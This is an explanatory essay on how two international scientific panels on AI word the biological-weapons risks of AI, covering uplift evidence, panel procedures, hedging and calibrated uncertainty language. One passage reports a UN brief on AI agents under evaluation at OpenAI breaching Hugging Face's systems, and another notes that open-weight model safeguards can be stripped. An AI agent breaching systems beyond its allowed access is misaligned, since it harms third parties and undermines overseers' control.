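# How international scientific panels word the biological risks of AI

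## The panels, their reports and the biological question

Two international panels of scientists write reports for governments on what artificial intelligence can do and what harm it may cause, and both have published short passages on biological weapons. The older panel produces the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several AI companies added extra protections to models they launched in 2025 because they "could not exclude the possibility that these models could assist novices" who wanted to make biological or chemical weapons.

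That sentence may well be of little use to a government reader, such as a health ministry official deciding whether to pay for better disease surveillance or press for checks on synthetic DNA orders. It would be true if the models added almost nothing to what a search engine offers and the developers were just being careful, but also if the models could guide an untrained person through much of the work and the tests were too weak to show it. It gives no probability, and the next sentence acknowledges that it is hard to assess how far material barriers still hold people back. The official therefore learns that several companies were worried enough to act, but very little about how large the risk is.

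### Where the reports come from

The International AI Safety Report began at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), thirty nations agreed there to develop an independent report on the risks and capabilities of the most advanced AI, and the UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to deliver it. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out work on a computer with little supervision). More than 100 experts take part, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations who comment on drafts. For 2026 the writers narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, so they dropped subjects such as bias and copyright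 but kept biology. The team also issues shorter Key Updates between full editions.

The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, according to the Panel's *FAQ*, and the Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026. The members serve in a personal capacity. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

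The UN Panel's remit is much the wider of the two, ranging from jobs and farming to child safety and neglected languages. But the resolution confines the Panel to non-military matters, and in its first report the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) took this to exclude the malicious use of biological technology wherever the military domain is concerned. Its biological finding therefore covers only non-State actors, meaning individuals and private groups. Bengio and colleagues have no such restriction, but they note that the relevant data is often classified, especially where it concerns states. Neither report contains much information on whether AI is helping governments' weapons programmes.

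The two bodies also overlap. Bengio leads both, with Ressa as co-chair at the UN. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the UN Panel, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The UN Panel cites that report several times, including for the "evidence dilemma", the panels' name for the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. When both texts take the same cautious line on biology, their agreement therefore does not amount to two independent findings.

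Since July 2026 the UN Panel has added two thematic briefs, which are short papers on single subjects. One examines how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel announced this brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The other covers how countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models, as Xinhua reported in *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

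| Date | Publication | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | International AI Safety Report, interim version | AI Seoul Summit |
| 29 January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first full edition | AI Action Summit, Paris |
| From October 2025 | International AI Safety Report, Key Updates | Developments between editions |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second full edition | India AI Impact Summit |
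| 1 July 2026 | UN Panel, preliminary report | Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva |
| 21 September 2026 | UN Panel, first thematic brief | AI agents and loss of control |
| November 2026 | UN Panel, second thematic brief | National AI capacity |

Neither brief is about biological weapons. The panels' views on that subject are still found in the February Safety Report, which has a whole section on biological and chemical risks, and the July UN report, which has one sentence on the misuse of biology and a few passing mentions. The Safety Report is the fuller account, but it draws on evidence published before December 2025, which is now at least a year old. The UN Panel plans its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page.

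### What the panels are trying to find out

The biological question is whether AI increases the number of people who could deliberately cause a large outbreak of disease, by how much, and what obstacles they would still face.

The number depends heavily on who gets the help. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes people with existing expertise more efficient or enables novices, people with little prior knowledge of the work, to do things they could not do before. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people in the world have the necessary skills. If AI makes each of them twice as fast, there are still 1,000. If there are also ten million science graduates and AI brings one in every thousand of them up to the same level, the total rises to 11,000. The Safety Report contains no real figures of this kind.

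The word "novice" is also imprecise. A biology student is a novice compared with a professional virologist but something of an expert compared with a lawyer, and a finding about one of them may not apply to the others.

"By how much" is a question about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. Suppose 200 home cooks attempt a soufflé. Half of them may search the web, and 40 of those 100 succeed. The other half may also ask a chatbot, and 55 succeed. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If the first group had worked from memory, the uplift would have been much larger, so an uplift figure is close to useless without its baseline. The baseline matters especially in biology because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, much of the information is already online. AI adds speed and an answer fitted to the person's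 own problem.

Some experts argue that novices would face serious difficulty in acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures. These obstacles are real, but Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems can help people get round both regulatory and technical ones. The systems can also supply some "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that people usually pick up only by working in a laboratory. That weakens an older, comforting assumption that the hard part of biology is the hands-on work and that text can't teach it.

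Researchers cannot simply test whether AI helps people make biological weapons, because such a study might itself breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Some of the findings would also be an information hazard, meaning true information that may cause harm if it is published. Researchers therefore often use benign proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones, and leave open how well the results transfer. Some evaluators publish their results in little detail or withhold them altogether. When a panel's report is vague, it is therefore often hard for outsiders to tell whether the evidence does not exist or exists but nobody will publish it.

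### What a model can do and how likely harm is

Much of the confusion over these passages comes from treating a model's capability as if it were the likelihood of harm. You can't predict how many people will die on the roads next year from a car's top speed alone, because deaths also depend on drivers, weather, policing and hospitals.

The best-known capability result in the Safety Report is that o3, an OpenAI model, outperformed 94% of domain experts on a test of troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The test is relevant to only one or two of the steps needed to cause an outbreak deliberately. A person would have to want to cause one, get useful answers past the model's safeguards, act on them correctly in a laboratory, obtain the materials, avoid detection, and produce something that spreads.

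A rough calculation, which is not the panels' own, makes the gap easier to see. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of people able to make a serious attempt, multiplied by the share of them who would try, multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. AI could clearly increase the number of people able to try. But doubling that number would double the expected attacks only if the newcomers were as willing to try and as likely to succeed as the people who were already able, and a beginner with a chatbot may fail far more often than a trained scientist would. Because an outbreak can be enormous, the risk still matters even if the probability of a successful attack is very low.

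Even capability varies more than a single score suggests, because it depends on which version of a model people can use. In one recent study, AI systems without the relevant safeguards helped people substantially more on proxy tasks than the internet alone did. The public normally uses these systems with filters, but the filters are imperfect, and users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, but they used few participants and older models.

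Both panels distinguish AI's capabilities from the likelihood of harm. Bengio and colleagues state that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but that substantial uncertainty remains about what this means for risk in practice. They identify the step from demonstrated capabilities to estimates of risk as the main gap in the evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes the same distinction in its single sentence on the subject, stating that studies show AI is progressively lowering the expertise a person needs, but that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The Panel put that sentence in a list of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions.

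The evidence does not support reading the 94% as something like the chance of a catastrophe, or reading "poorly understood" as "probably small". Evaluators mostly test one AI tool at a time, whereas a real project might use several together, and Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether such tests overestimate or underestimate the risk.

### Informing governments without advising them

Some of the caution in these texts comes from the way groups write. A hedge is a word or clause that weakens a claim or limits who is committed to it. For example, "the shop may be shut" weakens the claim, while "my neighbour thinks the shop is shut" commits only the neighbour to it. The sentence about novices contains both kinds of hedge, since "could" weakens the claim and the doubt is attributed to the developers.

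When a panel reaches consensus, its members agree to publish a text in the group's name, but they may not all accept every sentence. The UN Panel describes its report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. The Safety Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its Chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. Quoting the biological passage as the verdict of a hundred experts, or of thirty governments, therefore overstates their agreement.

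Both panels also limit their role to informing policy, not recommending it. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, and the UK government described the 2025 edition in the same terms. The UN Panel describes its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and its *FAQ* adds that the Panel will not set rules or enforce standards.

In their pages on biological risk, Bengio and colleagues discuss screening DNA orders to keep dangerous material from malicious buyers, but do not tell governments to require it. They also describe the choice between restricting openly available biological AI tools and supporting them for the sake of medicine, without recommending either. A health ministry official can learn from these pages which options exist and where the evidence is limited. The panels leave governments to decide how large a chance of an outbreak their country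 should tolerate and how much to spend on reducing it.

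## Setting up a panel: who writes, who reviews and who approves

A sentence about biological weapons may be hedged because the evidence is weak, or because someone with power over the text wanted it softer. To judge which, readers need to know who can change the sentence, who can only comment on it and who can block its publication. On both AI panels, the experts write the text. Governments created the panels and helped choose their members, and government nominees comment on one panel's drafts, but no government can veto any of the wording.

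### How a draft moves through the Safety Report

Besides the Chair, 33 people wrote the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues list two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24, most of them from universities, think tanks and research institutes. The list is organised by role, not by section, so readers cannot tell from it who drafted the pages on biology.

The writers first send early drafts to outside specialists in each subject. They then combine the parts and send the full draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations, to 24 senior advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The senior advisers disagree about a good deal. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, while Arvind Narayanan argues for treating it as a normal technology. The writers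 and the Chair then adopt the comments they think appropriate.

Some reviewers have a direct interest in the biological pages. OpenAI, one of 18 companies on the list, makes o3, the model that outscored 94% of experts on the virology test. The informal reviewers include Jasper Götting, Seth Donoughe and Dan Hendrycks, who helped create that test. Few people know its weaknesses better, which makes them useful reviewers, but they also have a stake in how seriously governments take the result. None of these reviewers had the power to change the text.

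The secretariat's staff work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models itself, and at Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. Under the original rules, the secretariat collects the Advisory Panel's comments, coordinates the edits that follow and advises the Chair on how to make the report suit policymakers. It has no formal say over the findings, but because it turns the comments into a list of edits, it probably has some influence over which comments get attention.

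### Who has the last word

Those rules come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of principles and procedures published three months before the interim version. They give the Chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and content, including the wording.

They also set out how to handle disagreement. The Advisory Panel should meet at least twice while a report is being prepared, with the Chair presiding. The Chair and the secretariat try to bring the panel's members to a consensus on the content. If they fail, the Chair decides. The members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

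Suppose a nominee finds "could not exclude" alarmist and wants the report to state that the tests proved no danger. The nominee could not delete the sentence, but the Chair would look for wording that both the nominee and the writers could accept, perhaps by adding a clause on the limits of the tests. If that failed, the Chair could keep the original sentence and offer the nominee a footnote.

According to the 2026 edition, the Advisory Panel "provided technical feedback only", and the writing team, led by the Chair, jointly had full discretion over the content. The 2024 rules had reserved the final decision for the Chair. The 2026 edition also does not mention seeking consensus among the nominees.

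The two accounts are partly compatible, since a Chair can seek consensus without giving anyone a veto. But they would lead the Chair to handle objections differently. A Chair who must seek consensus on content has to negotiate even with a nominee who dislikes a conclusion for political reasons. If nominees may give only technical feedback, the Chair can ask that person for evidence and move on if none arrives.

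It is unclear whether the 2024 rules still applied in 2026. They covered the two versions of the first report and called for a review before any later one. The UK government (2025) confirmed that the January 2025 edition followed them. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) notice, last updated in July 2025, still presented them as the working rules while mentioning the upcoming second edition. For the 2026 text, the writers' own description of the process is the safer guide.

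The arrangement is fairly quick, as the 2026 edition came out a year after planning began in February 2025. It also brings some government support without giving governments control of the text. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* list of members, nominees are expected to share and promote the findings in their countries. Canada chose its Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer, while Brazil and Chile chose academics. The countries that Bengio and colleagues name in the 2026 edition include China but not the United States.

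Seeking that support may soften the report's wording. A Chair who hopes that some thirty nominees will promote a report at home has a reason to settle an argument with a milder verb or a phrase such as "some experts". This is a guess based on the incentives, and no public evidence shows that it happened to the biological pages.

### How the UN Panel got its members and its rules

The UN Panel's members were chosen through a more political process, but then had far more freedom. Under General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General ran an open call and recommended 40 people. The criteria were expertise in AI and related fields, a mix of disciplines, and balance by region and gender. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not apply. The Philippine newspaper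 Inquirer reported that the UN's digital technology office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO reviewed the candidates.

The General Assembly then approved the 40 names as a single list on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). After the vote, governments had no formal say over the text. In its *FAQ*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that its findings do not go through UN review or approval, and that its secretariat helps when asked but does not direct the science.

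The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Bengio (Canada) and Ressa (the Philippines). Members must disclose conflicts of interest and keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution contains no rules on how the Panel should draft reports, settle disputes or vote. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. Developing countries had wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The members therefore had to write their own rules while writing their first report.

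The co-chairs described those rules at the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) on 19 June. The members divided themselves into seven working groups. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no more say than other members, and every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. After a retreat in Madrid in April, volunteers from each group formed a small editorial team to make urgent decisions about the text. A single group covered security, systems and the environment. Biological misuse would most naturally have fallen to that group, which may help explain why the subject got so little space, though neither co-chair offered that explanation.

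Bengio also told the Assembly that, at the end of the writing, each member had time to read the whole report and either sign off or dissent. The report would have recorded any dissent, but nobody dissented. No member could veto what most of the others thought. Neither co-chair gave a figure for the majority a disputed sentence needed.

At the United Nations press briefing on 1 July, Ressa called the report the minimum that all the members agreed on. That is hard to take literally, because under the report's own disclaimer, members aren't expected to endorse every point. A sentence can appear because most members support it and the rest don't mind enough to dissent from the whole document, which would rarely seem worth doing over one line about biology.

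Ressa said more about which way bargaining pushes a text. She told the Assembly that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She said governments were getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Bengio added that seeking consensus sometimes meant writing about what enough members agreed on. A group that works this way can lose strong claims without anyone arguing that they are false.

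The Panel worked quickly, and Ressa estimated that the writing alone took about a month and a half. It has been slower to publish its working rules. The UK urged the members in February to make the rules public, and in June it asked whether the methodology would be published. Neither co-chair answered the question at the meeting, so much of what outsiders know about the Panel's decisions comes from the co-chairs' spoken remarks.

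Governments also have some indirect influence over the Panel. The Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether the Panel's mandate continues, and the resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to support the work with voluntary contributions. Members who want the Panel to continue therefore have some reason not to anger governments, though it is not known whether this affected any of the Panel's wording.

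### The non-military limit

Procedure most clearly affects the UN Panel's biological text through the Panel's mandate, which is limited to non-military AI, and the Panel states this openly. The limit grew stricter as governments negotiated. In an early draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the word "non-military" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that had called for such a panel. In the next draft, the resolution itself "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. By the draft of 17 July 2025, the limit also covered the Panel's activities, and the General Assembly adopted that wording in August.

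The final wording in the resolution's preamble excludes "artificial intelligence for military purposes" but does not mention biology. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI itself interpreted this as excluding chemical and biological misuse "to the extent that they concern military domain".

That reading of the mandate clearly includes a lone extremist with a chatbot and excludes an army laboratory with the same chatbot. Harder cases include a government that secretly helps a private group and a civilian institute whose work is later taken over by an army. The phrase "to the extent" gives no rule for either.

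The Panel could have read the limit more narrowly, arguing that a commercial chatbot is a civilian product whoever uses it, and that its effect on access to biological knowledge is therefore a civilian question. But governments had just tightened the limit over several drafts, and some were watching how the Panel applied it. At the June meeting Russia asked that the report deal purely with non-military uses. Bengio replied that the Panel had not covered truly military applications, but that AI's knowledge also raised security problems involving criminals, terrorists and other non-State actors. The published text takes the same position.

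That evidence is not enough to attribute the exclusion to Russia, because the resolution was ten months old by then and the report was almost finished. It is on record that governments wrote a limit and that the Panel read it broadly. The Panel's silence on state programmes is therefore best read as a matter of jurisdiction, and it is not evidence of how large the danger is.

Other bodies cover only part of what the Panel leaves out. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, describes separate UN discussions of military AI, including informal exchanges that the General Assembly agreed to hold in 2026. A question about AI in a state's biological programme is relevant to both those discussions and the Biological Weapons Convention, but could easily go unaddressed in both.

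### Giving governments a vote on the text

The AI panels could have followed the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that has assessed climate science since 1988. Its member governments help define the questions and comment on drafts. They then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which means government delegates must agree to each sentence before it is published.

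Scientists write a long report and a short summary. Delegates then meet for about a week and go through the summary on a screen, sentence by sentence. If one delegation objects, the chair looks for wording that everybody can accept, sometimes by sending the objectors and the scientists to a side room. The scientists can reject a change that contradicts the long report, but they cannot force the delegates to accept a sentence, even if it is true.

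In April 2014, for example, delegates meeting in Berlin cut figures from the draft summary of the IPCC's report on reducing emissions. The figures grouped countries by income and showed how each group's emissions had changed, and some governments feared that these groupings would count against them in climate negotiations. Nobody had shown the data to be wrong, and it stayed in the full report. Several scientists who had worked on the report described the dispute in *Science* that July.

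In return, the IPCC gets a kind of government support that neither AI panel has. Ministers will find it awkward to dismiss a sentence that their own delegation accepted. Getting that support takes time and political bargaining. Oweke puts the IPCC's assessment cycle at six to seven years and writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A biological assessment on that schedule would describe AI models that are no longer in use. United Nations University (2025) likewise concluded that reporting on AI needs to be faster than that of traditional panels.

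At the United Nations briefing, Bengio defended the UN Panel's design by pointing to the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary. He said that people who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. He argued that accuracy suffers when people negotiate facts together with their preferences. The drawback is that governments can more easily ignore wording they took no part in.

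A group at Oxford proposed a compromise while the UN negotiations were still under way. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested two main bodies: a committee of 15 to 20 experts to draft the annual report, and a council of 40 member states to approve it. The experts' text would stand unless a two-thirds majority of the council voted to change it, though any state on the council could attach a dissenting footnote.

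If 40 states vote, a two-thirds majority is 27, so 26 governments could not rewrite a sentence about biological risk. A single government that disliked the sentence could only add a footnote. The rule is a strong defence against a lone objector, and Morse and colleagues chose it partly because there is no time to use the IPCC's method for an annual report.

The same rule would also let 27 governments overrule the experts on a scientific point, which IPCC delegates cannot do if the change contradicts the underlying report. Approving the report as a whole would also take two-thirds of the council, so 14 governments could withhold approval until the experts changed a passage. Morse and colleagues prefer consensus for the final approval, and they want the experts to agree on their draft by consensus too, so much of the softening might happen before any state voted. As a partial remedy, they propose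 a norm that the experts include every credible position on an issue. The General Assembly instead chose a single panel of 40 individuals, with no council of states.

A third option would put the work inside the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty has no permanent scientific body, though its members have discussed creating one for many years. In December 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the Convention, and its tasks included work on a mechanism for reviewing science and technology. The mechanism could let every member state send experts, use a small selected group, or combine the two. The members were still negotiating in August 2025.

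Such a body would have an advantage over the UN Panel. The Convention exists to prohibit state weapons programmes, so a non-military limit would make no sense there. Its experts would also know the biology well. But the Convention's members decide by consensus, so one government can block the creation of the body, as the long delay suggests, and could later hold up any conclusion that needed the members' approval. If the members create the body, a cautious text from it would probably describe trends in technology at length and avoid commenting on any particular country.

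| Design | Who controls a sentence | Where caution could enter | What a reader might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The Chair and writers; nominees only comment | Efforts to satisfy many reviewers | Doubts attributed to developers or "some experts" |
| UN Panel | The members; none has a veto | Bargaining among 40 people; the non-military limit | A short sentence that nearly everyone can accept; silence on states |
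| IPCC | Scientists draft; any government can hold up the summary | The approval meeting | A summary blander than the chapters beneath it |
| Oxford proposal | Experts draft; 27 of 40 states can amend | Bargaining before the final vote | Footnotes, or changes that no expert proposed |
| Biological Weapons Convention body | Not yet agreed; the treaty's members work by consensus | Negotiation over its remit and findings | General trends, with no country named |

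### Separating procedure from evidence

Most of the last two columns is inference. The record supports three narrower claims: IPCC delegates cut accurate material in 2014, the UN Panel set aside part of biological misuse because of its mandate, and Ressa, who was present, has said that consensus pulled the UN text towards the centre. She was describing the whole report, so her account does not show that anyone weakened the sentence on biology.

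Both AI panels' texts hedge on biology, even though no government could veto either one. The nominees who read the Safety Report could only comment, and the UN Panel had no government review at all. Weak evidence is therefore a more plausible explanation for the caution than it would be for an IPCC summary, but the experts may have softened sentences to satisfy each other or because they anticipated how governments would react. The two panels also overlap in people and sources, so they are not independent cases.

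A better test would trace one sentence from first draft to print, along with each reviewer's comment on it and the writers' reply. Outsiders can do this for much of a climate report because the IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments and the writers' replies. The Safety Report names its reviewers but does not publish their comments, so an outsider cannot tell whether a "could" in the pages on biological risks came from the first draft, a government's nominee or a company whose model the sentence describes.

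## Turning incomplete biological evidence into sentences

Bengio and colleagues had little firm evidence to cite when they wrote "could" in their pages on biological risk. The main gaps are uplift studies that may be illegal to run, reliance on benign proxy tasks, classified data, and results that evaluators withhold. They do not use these gaps to explain their wording, but each one seems to lead to a particular kind of hedge.

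The most direct study would compare two groups of people working towards a biological weapon, one with AI and one without. Lacking such a study, a drafter cannot say whether AI has enabled novices to make weapons. The drafter can only write about what might happen, using "can", "could" or "may".

A gain on a harmless proxy task may not carry over to the dangerous one it stands in for, so a careful drafter reports the result and warns readers how far to trust it.

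Some numbers are missing because the data is classified. An intelligence service may know how many groups have tried to make biological weapons and how far they got, but the drafters can't cite figures they haven't seen. Without those figures, they can write that AI raises the risk, but not how high the risk was before or how high it is now.

If a company announces the conclusion of an evaluation but withholds the data, outsiders cannot check the conclusion, so drafters can only report that the company reached it.

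Because of these gaps, nobody can give a well-founded probability of an attack. A sentence about a published study should still include how many people took part and how much better they did.

### Five kinds of hedge

The Safety Report's section on biological and chemical risks, about seven pages long, uses five kinds of hedge. The last column of the table matters most, because a reader learns very little from a claim that almost nothing could make false.

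| Kind of hedge | Wording in the Safety Report | What the panel commits itself to | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | AI systems "may also assist threat actors" | There is at least one way in which AI might help somebody who intends harm | Proof that AI could help no such person |
| Failure to exclude | Developers "could not rule out the possibility" of assistance to novices | Developers assessed their models and did not establish that they were safe in this respect | Evidence that the developers had ruled it out, or had added safeguards for some other reason |
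| Attribution | "Some experts argue that remaining barriers" are still a serious challenge | More than one expert holds this view | Evidence that hardly any expert holds it |
| Comment on evidence | "larger studies are needed to confirm these results" | The existing studies are too small to settle the matter | A large enough study that the writers had missed |
| Missing quantity | AI "provided substantial assistance" on proxy tasks | In one study, the help was more than trivial | A measured effect close to zero |

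Saying that AI "may" help a malicious person is the safest wording for a drafter because nobody could prove it false, but it is also the least useful to a reader. "Can" is slightly different because it often reports something that researchers have seen. Bengio and colleagues, for example, have test results to support their statement that AI systems can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. But when they write that these systems can lower barriers of expertise and so allow more people to cause harm, it is unclear whether anyone has observed this or they merely expect it. Adding "in tests" or "in principle" would have made this clear.

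Attributing claims to "some experts" creates a different problem, because the phrase appears on both sides of the argument about novices. Some experts argue that the remaining obstacles are still a serious challenge, and some argue that AI makes weapons development "somewhat easier" than the internet alone does. The first view has three citations and the second has one, but a reader who skips the references will see two camps of equal size. The two views are also compatible, since AI could make weapons development easier and most novices may still fail. A minister could easily come away thinking that the experts contradict each other.

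Comments on evidence are more useful because readers can check them and see when they go out of date. The call for larger studies is a good example, since a much larger study appeared in the same month as the Safety Report.

Writers can apply caveats about evidence unevenly. Bengio and colleagues immediately criticise the earlier uplift studies, which found little or no effect, for small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants. They do not give the sample size of the recent study that found substantial help, and they caution only two pages later that its findings need confirmation. They may have had good reasons, since the earlier studies used older models. But someone who reads only that paragraph will probably trust the worrying result more than the reassuring ones, without knowing whether it came from a bigger study.

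The same section gives plenty of figures for what software can do, but uses adjectives for what people achieve with it. One study found that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those, or about 14% of the whole group, were fully open source. Another found that only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. The section also reports that o3 outscored 94% of experts. "Substantial" or "substantially" occurs five times in the section, three times about uncertainty and twice about the help that AI gives. Readers can't tell from this wording whether the uncertainty is large enough to outweigh the help.

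Using "substantial" instead of a number also makes a claim hard to refute. If AI raised a success rate by 15 percentage points, one expert might call that substantial and another modest, and neither would be wrong. Giving the figure lets readers judge the size of the increase for themselves.

### Why "could not exclude" is not a finding of danger

The best-known sentence in the section is about safety tests that failed to show that a model was safe. Developers who want to release a model without extra protections first try to show that it falls below some level of danger. If they can't, they treat the model as though it might be above that level, even if no test result was alarming.

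Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company will call a model safe if fewer than 5% of novices can use it to complete a proxy task. It recruits 20 novices and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 14%, a group of 20 would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. By the usual statistical standard, the company therefore cannot exclude a rate of 14%, which is well above its 5% threshold. It would have to report that it could not exclude the danger, even though nobody had succeeded. To exclude a 5% rate, it would need about 60 novices, all failing.

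If 12 of the 20 had succeeded, the company could have used the same words. A reader who sees only "could not exclude" cannot tell which of these two situations it describes.

Bengio and colleagues describe three companies' cases in a separate box, and the cases differ. Anthropic found no definitive evidence that its Claude Opus 4 model had reached the relevant threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would find some. OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence about GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, and described its safeguards as precautionary. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an "early warning alert", which sounds more like a positive signal than an inconclusive test. The summary sentence gives all three cases the same description, which fits Anthropic's best.

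The Safety Report repeats the claim at least six times, with small changes of wording that alter it further. In two of those places, developers could not exclude the possibility that their models would "meaningfully" help novices, and the other four omit "meaningfully". Without that word the standard is impossible to meet, because even translating a page of a textbook gives some help, whereas a company could in principle pass a test for meaningful help. In one version, developers also could not "confidently" rule the possibility out, which suggests that they may have thought it improbable. The six versions are probably not meant as separate claims, but an official could quote any of them.

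The sentence is still weak evidence that the danger has grown, though it doesn't indicate how large the danger is. OpenAI activated this set of safeguards for the first time, and Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released at its stricter safety level. The most obvious explanation for both changes is that models had become more capable, since scores on the relevant tests were rising in the same period.

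A drafter could keep the caution and still say which case applies. For Anthropic, the sentence might read, "Tests of Claude Opus 4 did not show that it had reached the company's threshold, but they were not conclusive, and the company added safeguards as a precaution." The panel would then be stating what the tests found as well as how the company reacted, and the sentence would be false if the tests had shown that the model reached the threshold.

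### Words with published meanings

The IPCC has spent years trying to make this sort of wording consistent. It uses calibrated language, in which each term for confidence or likelihood has a published meaning. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the version that later reports built on.

Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They separately rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to judge their confidence that the finding is valid, on a five-step scale from very low to very high.

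Likelihood is a separate scale, used when a panel can put a probability on an outcome. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Confidence and likelihood are easy to mix up. You can have very high confidence that a fair coin has only a 50% chance of landing heads, and very low confidence in a stranger's claim that a horse has a 90% chance of winning.

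If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the rules tell authors to report those two ratings and assign no confidence level. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. In every case they should write a traceable account, a description in the chapter of how the evidence led to the rating. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn authors against findings "so general that they lose substantive meaning", and several sentences in the table above fit that description.

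"Substantial uncertainty" can mean that few good studies exist or that experts who have read the same studies disagree. More studies would help with the lack of evidence but might not settle the disagreement. Calibrated language would separate the two, though it would not supply the missing biological evidence. Under the IPCC's rules, a drafter would have to rate evidence and agreement separately. As an illustration, the claim that AI matches experts on written tests might be rated "medium evidence, high agreement", and the claim that it helps novices in a real laboratory "limited evidence, low agreement". A health ministry could use those ratings to decide, for example, to pay for laboratory trials instead of more written tests.

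Neither AI panel appears to have such a system. The Safety Report's long glossary defines "hallucination", "hazard" and "evidence dilemma" but not "confidence" or "likelihood", and its opening pages on scope and method contain no scale for either. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also published no scale with its July report. The panel lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw "confident" conclusions, but it does not explain how much confidence a conclusion requires.

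The UN Panel's sentence on biology would probably also fall short of the requirement for a traceable account. It begins with "Studies show" and then states without a hedge that AI is progressively lowering the expertise a person needs. It gives no reference, so readers can't tell which studies the Panel meant or whether they measured test scores or people's performance. Five months earlier, Bengio and colleagues had described the evidence of real-world uplift as "mixed". The unhedged claim may therefore need more support than the cautious half of the sentence.

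Readers may not follow published definitions. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes an experiment in which people read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put a number on each probability term. Their answers differed significantly from the official meanings.

Budescu and other colleagues repeated the work on a much larger scale in 2014. They surveyed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the science news site SciDev.Net. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of respondents interpreted the terms as the IPCC did. People tended to read high probabilities as lower than the IPCC intended and low probabilities as higher.

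When people saw the numerical range as well as the words, the share who understood the terms correctly rose, but only to 40%. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reported that the combined format helped in every country. The participants were members of the public reading about climate, and officials who regularly handle risk assessments might do better. Even so, the results favour printing the number beside the word over putting definitions in an appendix, where the IPCC has usually kept them.

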